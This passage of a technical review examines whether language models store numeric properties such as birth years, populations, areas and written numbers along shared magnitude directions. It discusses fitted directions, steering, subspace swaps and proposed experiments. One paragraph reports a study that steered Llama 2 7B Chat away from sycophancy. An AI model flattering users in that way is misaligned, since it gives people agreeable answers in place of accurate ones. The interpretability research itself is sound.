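They interpret the effect as evidence that numbers in the prompt temporarily change a shared internal subspace. But the examples in their printed prompt ask about the same property as the final question, so the areas of other towns would pull the estimate of Sapporo's area even if area had an entirely separate direction. The pull may also be partly reasonable, since a model with an uncertain estimate of Sapporo's area could use the examples as evidence of the expected range. A better test of sharing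 would give populations in the examples and then ask for a birth year.

### Why correlated properties can seem to share a direction

None of these experiments changes an activation directly, so they can't show whether pushing along one property's direction changes another property. One way to go further is to compare the directions themselves. Two single directions can be compared by the cosine between them, and two subspaces are usually compared by their principal angles. If the columns of matrices $A$ and $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values of $A^\top B$ are the cosines of these angles. The largest singular value corresponds to the most closely aligned pair of directions.

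If the first two coordinate axes span the birth-year subspace and the first and third span the death-year subspace, the subspaces share one direction and are otherwise orthogonal, so the cosines of their principal angles are 1 and 0. The largest cosine alone would make the subspaces seem identical. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) compares behaviours using the average of the squared cosines, which is 0.5 in this example.

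An overlap between subspaces also needs a baseline. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces as its baseline when it compared tasks on cyclic concepts, which wrap around as the months do. In a Llama model, the subspaces that held the answers to different tasks overlapped far more than random ones around layers 16 to 20. But beating a random baseline is a weak test, because two random five-dimensional subspaces in a 4,096-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of only about 0.001.

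A more serious problem is that PLS can find similar directions for two properties that the model encodes completely separately. Let $q_A$ and $q_P$ be a town's area and population in standard units, with correlation $\rho$, and suppose that its activation is

$$x = q_A\, s_A + q_P\, s_P + r,$$

where $s_A$ and $s_P$ are perpendicular directions of length one and $r$ is unrelated to either value. The first PLS direction for area is the sum of the activations weighted by area. Because towns with large areas also tend to have large populations, this sum includes some of $s_P$ as well:

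$$w_A \propto s_A + \rho\, s_P, \qquad w_P \propto \rho\, s_A + s_P .$$

The cosine between the two is $2\rho/(1+\rho^2)$. Area and population have a real correlation of 0.57, which gives a cosine of 0.86 even though their codes have nothing in common. Birth and death years have a correlation of 0.96, which gives a cosine above 0.99.

Pushing along $w_A$ would also move population by 0.57 standard deviations for every standard deviation of area, without the model inferring anything. Real correlations can therefore create side effects in two ways, through the model's inferences and through the fitted direction. The angles between directions are informative only if the researcher fits the directions on entities for which the two properties are unrelated.

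Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, ran such a test on networks that process images rather than text. They made 18,000 images of white and black dots, varying the total number of dots and the proportion of white ones separately. They found a subspace for each quantity and measured the angle between them. Training on natural images increased this angle in all twelve networks.

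They also removed one quantity's subspace from the activations and measured how much worse a fixed linear decoder became at reading the other quantity. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same size. They then distorted the activations to change the angle by up to 15 degrees in either direction. A larger angle reduced the damage from removing the other quantity, but it had little effect on how accurately new decoders could read both quantities from the distorted activations. Accurate decoding therefore didn't mean the two quantities were independent. Similarly, high $R^2$ values for birth year and death year don't show whether a model can change one without the other.

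### Removing the other property's direction

Heinzerling and Inui suggest finding more specific directions by constraining the regression to minimize side effects. A simpler version is to take the fitted direction for area, subtract the part along the fitted direction for population, and steer along what remains. If population still rises, the overlap between the fitted directions can't be the cause.

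With correlated properties, though, this subtraction goes too far. In the example of the two separate codes, removing $w_P$ from $w_A$ leaves a direction proportional to

$$s_A - \rho\, s_P .$$

Removing the direction that PLS fitted for population from $w_A$ leaves a direction that is perpendicular to the fitted one but not to $s_P$, the direction that actually holds population. A push along what remains would therefore raise the area and lower the population. Removing the full regression direction works better, because in this simple case that direction is exactly $s_P$, and removing it from $w_A$ leaves $s_A$. In a real model, a researcher would need to check with steering that the removed direction is the one the later layers use.

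In the closest published experiment, which steered behaviour rather than numeric attributes, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat less sycophantic but warmer, two traits whose steering directions are similar. Their paper, *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, reports that the model chose the warm answer 61.5% of the time without steering. Steering against sycophancy alone cut this to 26.5%, and adding an ordinary push towards warmth raised it only to 30%. Converting the activations to coordinates in which the two directions are perpendicular before steering raised it to 42%, with the same level of sycophancy, so the interference was smaller but still substantial.

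The method may not remove the overlap in the way a test of numeric properties would require. According to the published steps, adding $\delta$ to one of the new coordinates and converting back gives $x + \delta u_j$, where $u_j$ is the original steering direction. This is the same as an ordinary push, so the improvement must come from how far the method pushes along each direction. A second version, which sets a coordinate to a chosen value instead of adding to it, reached 43%.

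### Testing properties that don't go together

The best evidence from interventions comes from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, a benchmark for changing one attribute of an entity without changing its others. They swapped parts of Llama 2 7B's activations between entities instead of adding a direction. For example, they replaced the part of Paris's activation that lies in a chosen subspace with the same part of Tokyo's activation, taken from a sentence about Tokyo. If the subspace holds only latitude, the model should then give Tokyo's latitude for Paris but keep Paris's longitude.

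They found the subspaces by training. One method, distributed alignment search, rewards only the intended change. A second version adds a penalty for changing the other attributes, similar to the constraint Heinzerling and Inui propose. Averaged over all entity types, the penalty raised the combined score for changing the target attribute and preserving the others from 56.5% to 60.1% on new entities, and from 57.3% to 65.6% on new question wordings.

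The extra training could separate a city's language from its continent, but latitude and longitude remained difficult to separate. Changing the subspace found for one also changed the other, even with the penalty, and the same happened with all five supervised methods. Latitude and longitude are almost uncorrelated across real places, so the model can't have been inferring one from the other.

This is good evidence that two numeric properties can be entangled without a real correlation, but it probably isn't evidence of a shared magnitude direction. Huang and colleagues count a longitude as changed when it becomes the other city's longitude. Copying the size of Tokyo's latitude through a shared magnitude direction might raise or lower Paris's longitude, but it wouldn't turn it into Tokyo's. The subspace more likely holds the city's whole location. Their best subspaces used about 4% of the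 activation's dimensions, or roughly 160, which is easily enough to hold both coordinates. The published score is also based on a single predicted token, which may be only the first digit of a number, so some matches could be coincidences.

Later benchmarks haven't tested this result further. *MIB* (2025), which compares interpretability methods, reuses the city data but only for country, continent and language. *SAEBench* (2025), which evaluates sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into many simpler features), uses the same three attributes plus a Nobel laureate's country of birth, field and gender.

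No published study appears to have steered numeric properties using entities chosen to remove the real correlations. This would be fairly easy for area and population. A researcher could sort places into a grid by the logarithms of both values and draw the same number from each cell, so that large, sparsely populated places balance small, crowded ones. For birth and death years, a researcher could fit the death-year direction only on people born in the same decade, whose death years differ almost entirely because of how long they lived. People's birth year and the year they started work are so closely correlated that few suitable people would remain. Birth year and award year, which the data from Huang and colleagues include for 928 Nobel laureates, are a more promising pair.

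Elevation and population need little selection because their real correlation is already slightly negative. Both the model's inferences and the tilt in the fitted direction should therefore make population fall slightly as elevation rises. If pushing along the elevation direction still raised population by clearly more than the random and shuffled controls did, a shared magnitude direction would be a much more plausible explanation.

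## Whether plain numbers, units and formats share a magnitude code

If a model represented "larger" along one direction for birth years, populations and elevations, it might also use that direction for numbers written in a prompt, such as 52, $5.7 \times 10^2$ or 3 km. Written numbers are easier to study than facts about people because the researcher knows the exact value and can present it in several forms. Cacioli found a roughly logarithmic arrangement for numbers, durations and distances. But quantities can share this arrangement without lying along the same direction, and much of the newer evidence depends on this distinction.

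### Two number lines at right angles

Suppose a model has two numbers per activation and represents 1, 2 and 3 differently when counting ("I have 3 apples") and when ordering ("the number after two is three").

| Number | Counting | Ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |

The counting line and the ordering line have the same structure, because a quarter turn, $Q(a, b) = (-b, a)$, maps the first onto the second and preserves the distance between any two numbers. But the lines are perpendicular, so if the later layers read the count as $x \cdot (1,0)$ and the position as $x \cdot (0,1)$, adding $\alpha(1,0)$ changes the count by $\alpha$ and leaves the position unchanged. To change the position, the researcher has to rotate the added vector first, since $Q(\alpha, 0) = (0, \alpha)$.

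When the angle between two lines is less than 90 degrees, steering along one changes the value read from the other in proportion to the cosine of that angle. A method that compares only the distances between points within each line gives the same score at every angle.

It is also a mistake to assume that points in different regions need different pushes. The points (1, 5), (2, 5) and (3, 5) lie in a different region from the counting line but run parallel to it, so the same push works for both.

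A regression on both tasks together is also misleading. The dot product with (1, 1) gives the right number for all six points in the table, so the pooled regression fits perfectly, and a push along (1, 1) changes both readings. A researcher could easily mistake (1, 1) for a shared magnitude direction, although it is only the sum of two separate ones. A better test is to fit the direction on one task and apply it to the other.

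Any two straight, evenly spaced lines match after rotation and rescaling, so shared structure is informative only when it is more complex than a line.

### The same digits in different tasks

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, argue that tasks share the relations between numbers. They put the numbers 1 to 9 into sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order, parity (odd or even) and primality, with five sentences per task. They ran the sentences through BERT and GPT-2 (two older models), Qwen2.5 7B, and a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained further on mathematics, and saved the number's activation about three quarters of the way through the layers.

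Each comparison between two tasks used the shift, rotation and rescaling that best laid one task's nine points over the other's. The remaining error averaged about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when the numbers were shuffled. The relations between the numbers were therefore very similar from task to task.

They then measured how much of the variation in one task's activations lay along the main directions of variation in another's. In the mathematical Qwen model this was usually below 20%, and it reached 36 to 42% only for closely related tasks, such as naming the next and the previous number. But they also found weighted sums of each task's activations that rise and fall together, with correlations typically between 0.80 and 0.90. They conclude that each task has its own subspace and that linear maps connect most of these subspaces.

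The evidence for separate subspaces is weaker than it looks, because the activations vary with wording as well as with the number. Suppose magnitude lies along the same direction in two tasks and accounts for a fifth of the variation, while the rest comes from wording that the tasks don't share. The overlap would be only 20%, even though steering along that direction would work in both. The high correlations also need a baseline, since each task has only 45 activations, from nine numbers in five sentences.

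Hu and colleagues also report that the direction separating odd from even numbers was almost perpendicular to magnitude (88.8 degrees), while the direction separating primes from composites was tilted (68.8 degrees). They point out that composites become more common among larger numbers. This explanation fits the averages from 1 to 9, where the odd numbers and the even numbers both average 5, but the primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75. A real correlation between two attributes can tilt a fitted direction, as with area and population.

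These findings are all correlational. Hu and colleagues didn't change any activations, so they don't show whether a change that makes a count larger would also shift a position in a sequence.

### Decimals and scientific notation

Different notations are a harder case, because 580 and $5.8 \times 10^2$ have the same value but little text in common. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* tested seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions such as "Which is larger, $5.7 \times 10^2$ or 580?" It then fitted regressions to predict the logarithm of each number from the activation at its last token.

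For Mistral 7B, a single regression on both notations reached an $R^2$ above 0.998, with a median error of about 2.3% of the number's value. The median error is better evidence than the $R^2$ that the activations contain the value in some detail. The numbers had two to nine digits, in equal proportions, so if they were spread evenly within each length, a regression that recovered only the number of digits would have an $R^2$ of about 0.99.

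This isn't evidence of a common direction, though, because the regression was pooled. When the researchers fitted the regression on decimals alone and tested it on scientific notation, $R^2$ fell to 0.56. When they fitted it on scientific notation and tested it on decimals, $R^2$ fell to 0.34. The researchers suggest that a regression fitted on only one kind of number may rely on details that happen to work for that kind, even if a direction that works for both exists. The drop could also mean that the notations have partly different directions.

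The fit was also much weaker on numbers from scientific papers, with an $R^2$ of 0.51 and a median error of 19%. The researchers suggest that numbers with different roles in a text may occupy different subspaces, so no single regression fits them all. This would matter for entity properties, since birth years and populations also have different roles. But the researchers didn't fit separate regressions for different roles, and real papers differ from a fixed question in many other ways that could also weaken the fit.

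None of these results shows that the models use the direction. When asked directly, the models chose the larger number only 50 to 70% of the time, although a classifier on their activations was right more than 90% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that they never changed the activations while a model was answering. The closest they came to an intervention was changing the training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the comparisons raised average accuracy to 91.6%, and adding a reward for activations that a linear classifier could read raised it to 94.8%, which suggests that clearer internal comparisons help.

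### Is 3 km one magnitude?

A model could store 3 km as a single length, or it could store the number 3 and the unit km separately. The base-10 logarithm of the length in metres is $\log_{10} 3 + \log_{10} 1000 \approx 3.48$. A regression that recovers 3.48 doesn't show which way the model stores the length, because a weighted sum would also give this total if the number lay along one direction and the unit along another.

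Sasaki and colleagues therefore examined which version the models use when they compare quantities. For $r_1$ of unit $u_1$ and $r_2$ of unit $u_2$, the correct answer depends on the sign of

$$M = (\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s(u_1) - \log s(u_2)),$$

where $s(u)$ is the size of the unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the difference in numbers is 1.96 and the difference in units is −2, so $M \approx -0.04$ and 1.2 m is slightly longer. The number favours one answer and the unit the other.

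The regressions predict how strongly a model prefers one answer. The table gives their $R^2$ on new metric lengths for Qwen3 4B. Near-ties are pairs whose lengths differ by a factor of less than about 1.6.

| Information given to the regression | All pairs | Near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| The exact difference $M$ | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The difference in numbers and the difference in units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
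| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The crudest information predicts the preference best. In near-ties with different units, the larger number always comes with the smaller unit, so a model that relies on these two cues has to favor one over the other. A model that converted both lengths correctly would not behave like this. The comparison is slightly uneven because none of the regressions used the sign of $M$ alone, but this could hardly explain the result for near-ties, where the models often answered wrongly.

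The evidence so far is correlational, but Sasaki and colleagues also intervened. They trained one subspace for the difference in numbers and another for the difference in units, then swapped them between prompts, as Huang and colleagues did with cities. For example, the difference in numbers might come from "500 m or 5 m" (2) and the difference in units from "3 cm or 2 km" (−5). The total is −3, so the model should now choose the second quantity.

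At the last token of the second unit, Qwen3 4B gave the predicted answer 88 to 96% of the time in the layers with exact reported scores, compared with 50% for guessing. Subspaces trained to hold the two lengths on a common scale also did better than guessing, but scored lower at every layer shown. The ranking was the same for length and mass, for metric and imperial units, and in Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models of up to 32 billion parameters.

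This is good evidence that number and unit contribute separately to the comparison. It is weaker evidence about how a model stores 3 km before it has another quantity to compare it with, because the swaps replaced differences between two quantities. The subspaces also had 1,024 dimensions in total (256 gave the same ranking), so the result doesn't identify a single direction for the number or the unit. A version of Qwen3 4B that writes out its reasoning often converted the units explicitly, but the answers in these experiments were too short to include that step.

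### Sums in text and in images

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of shared structure against shared directions in *Beyond the Readout*. They tested Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that accepts text and images, on addition and subtraction problems with answers from 0 to 99. They presented each operation both as typed text and as a picture, which gave four conditions. For each condition, they trained a 22-dimensional subspace in layer 43 of 48, at the last token before the answer. Replacing the component in this subspace with the one from another problem made the model give that problem's full answer 69 to 86% of the time.

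They then used a subspace trained for one condition in a second condition. On their scale, 0% is the effect of a random subspace and 100% is the effect of the subspace trained for the second condition. Direct reuse between addition and subtraction in the same format scored 77%. The table gives the average scores for reuse between text and images with the same operation.

| What carries over between text and images | Score |
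|---|---|
| The subspace itself | 53.2% |
| A change of number, after a fitted rotation | 71.8% |
| A change of number, after a fitted rotation and rescaling | 91.4% |
| A change of number, after any fitted linear map | 96.3% |
| A change of number, after rescaling only | 0.6% |

Juan and colleagues conclude that text and images share one geometry in different coordinates. Their evidence is stronger than a match between two number lines, because the structure has 22 dimensions and they tested the maps on sums that weren't used to fit them. For pairs of conditions like typed addition and drawn subtraction, chaining two maps through an intermediate condition scored 79.9% on average, almost as high as a map fitted directly (80.7%).

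However, the failure of rescaling alone is not evidence that text and images use different directions. Each subspace has its own 22 coordinate axes, whose order and orientation are arbitrary, so matching them would take some rotation even if the two subspaces were identical. The evidence for different directions is that direct reuse achieved 53.2%, well below 100%. That figure is also well above zero, which suggests that text and images share some directions.

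### The number and the next digit

Two sums with the same result might also have similar activations because the model is about to write the same digit. To choose a token, a model takes the dot product of its final activation with a stored vector for each possible token. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, and the differences between its ten digit vectors span nine dimensions. Juan and colleagues used these differences to split their subspace into nine dimensions that directly affect the choice of digit and 13 "latent" dimensions that don't.

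In the main experiment, the nine dimensions came from one number and the 13 dimensions from another with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57.

| Nine dimensions from | 13 dimensions from | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 52 | 52 in 79.9% of cases |
| 52 | 57 | 57 in 69.2%, 52 in 3.7% |
| 52 | An unrelated number | 57 in 8.9% |

The probability of the first digit hardly changed (0.963 with matching parts and 0.965 with the mixture). When the researchers supplied the 5, the model's top choice for the next digit was the 7 in 77.6% of cases. With numbers that differ in both digits, such as 52 and 67, the model answered with a hybrid (here 57) in 51.6% of cases. So the latent part has little effect on the digit the model is writing but largely determines the next one.

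The latent part might then hold only the second digit, but another of their tests suggests that it holds more. After fitting maps between the latent parts on 80 of the 100 possible results, they asked which of the other 20 each remaining activation represented. The nearest match was correct 75.5% of the time. A perfect code for the second digit alone would score about 45%, because on average two of the 20 candidates end in each digit. Random 13-dimensional subspaces that avoid the digit vectors scored 38.3%.

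Even so, a code for which number comes next in the answer may not represent that number's size. Juan and colleagues always replaced one number's part with another's. To find a general way to go from $y$ to $y + 1$, they fitted a rotation, which found the right neighbour 65 to 70% of the time and became less accurate when repeated. They never fitted a fixed direction, or added one to see whether the answer rose steadily, so it is unclear whether these 22 dimensions contain a small-to-large direction.

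The latent part also isn't specific to arithmetic. When the prompt asked the model to repeat a number, the activations matched those from sums about as well as different kinds of sum matched each other, though this check involved no intervention. A replication in Ministral 3 14B found a similar structure but weaker control, and swaps produced the full intended answer only 30 to 40% of the time.

### From written numbers to birth years and populations

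None of these four studies tested remembered facts about people or places. The result on repeated numbers may partly carry over to such facts, since a model that answers "1902" also has to produce a number with several digits. If every numeric answer passes through a common late component, that component could cause some of the side effects between entity properties. But Heinzerling and Inui shifted the representations of names in much earlier layers, whereas the component shared by the sums is near the end. Even if the model uses a common code for numbers it is about to write, it might not store birth years and populations along a common direction.

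Latitudes in whole degrees would be a convenient test because many have two digits. Paris, for example, is at 49 degrees north. A researcher could take the latent part from a sum that equals 43 and insert it into a question about the latitude of Paris, just before the answer. If the model then answered 43, remembered and calculated numbers would share this late code. Repeating the swap at the city's name would test whether they share anything earlier.

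Finding a rotation between two entity properties is harder because their values have no obvious pairing. The number 3 in one task corresponds to 3 in another, but a birth year of 1902 has no natural counterpart among populations. Values could be paired by rank, but any two ordered lists can be paired that way. Years and elevations at least allow two definite pairings. The year 1200 could correspond to 1,200 metres, or to the elevation that is the same number of standard deviations from its average. Finding which pairing gives a map that works on new values would help answer Heinzerling and Inui's question about the units of a shared direction.

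The findings on units suggest a simpler experiment with elevation. Suppose a shift changes a town's stated elevation from 100 to 200 metres. If the shift acts on the height, it should also change the answer in feet from 328 to about 656. If it acts on the number the model is about to write, the answer in feet might rise by only about 100.
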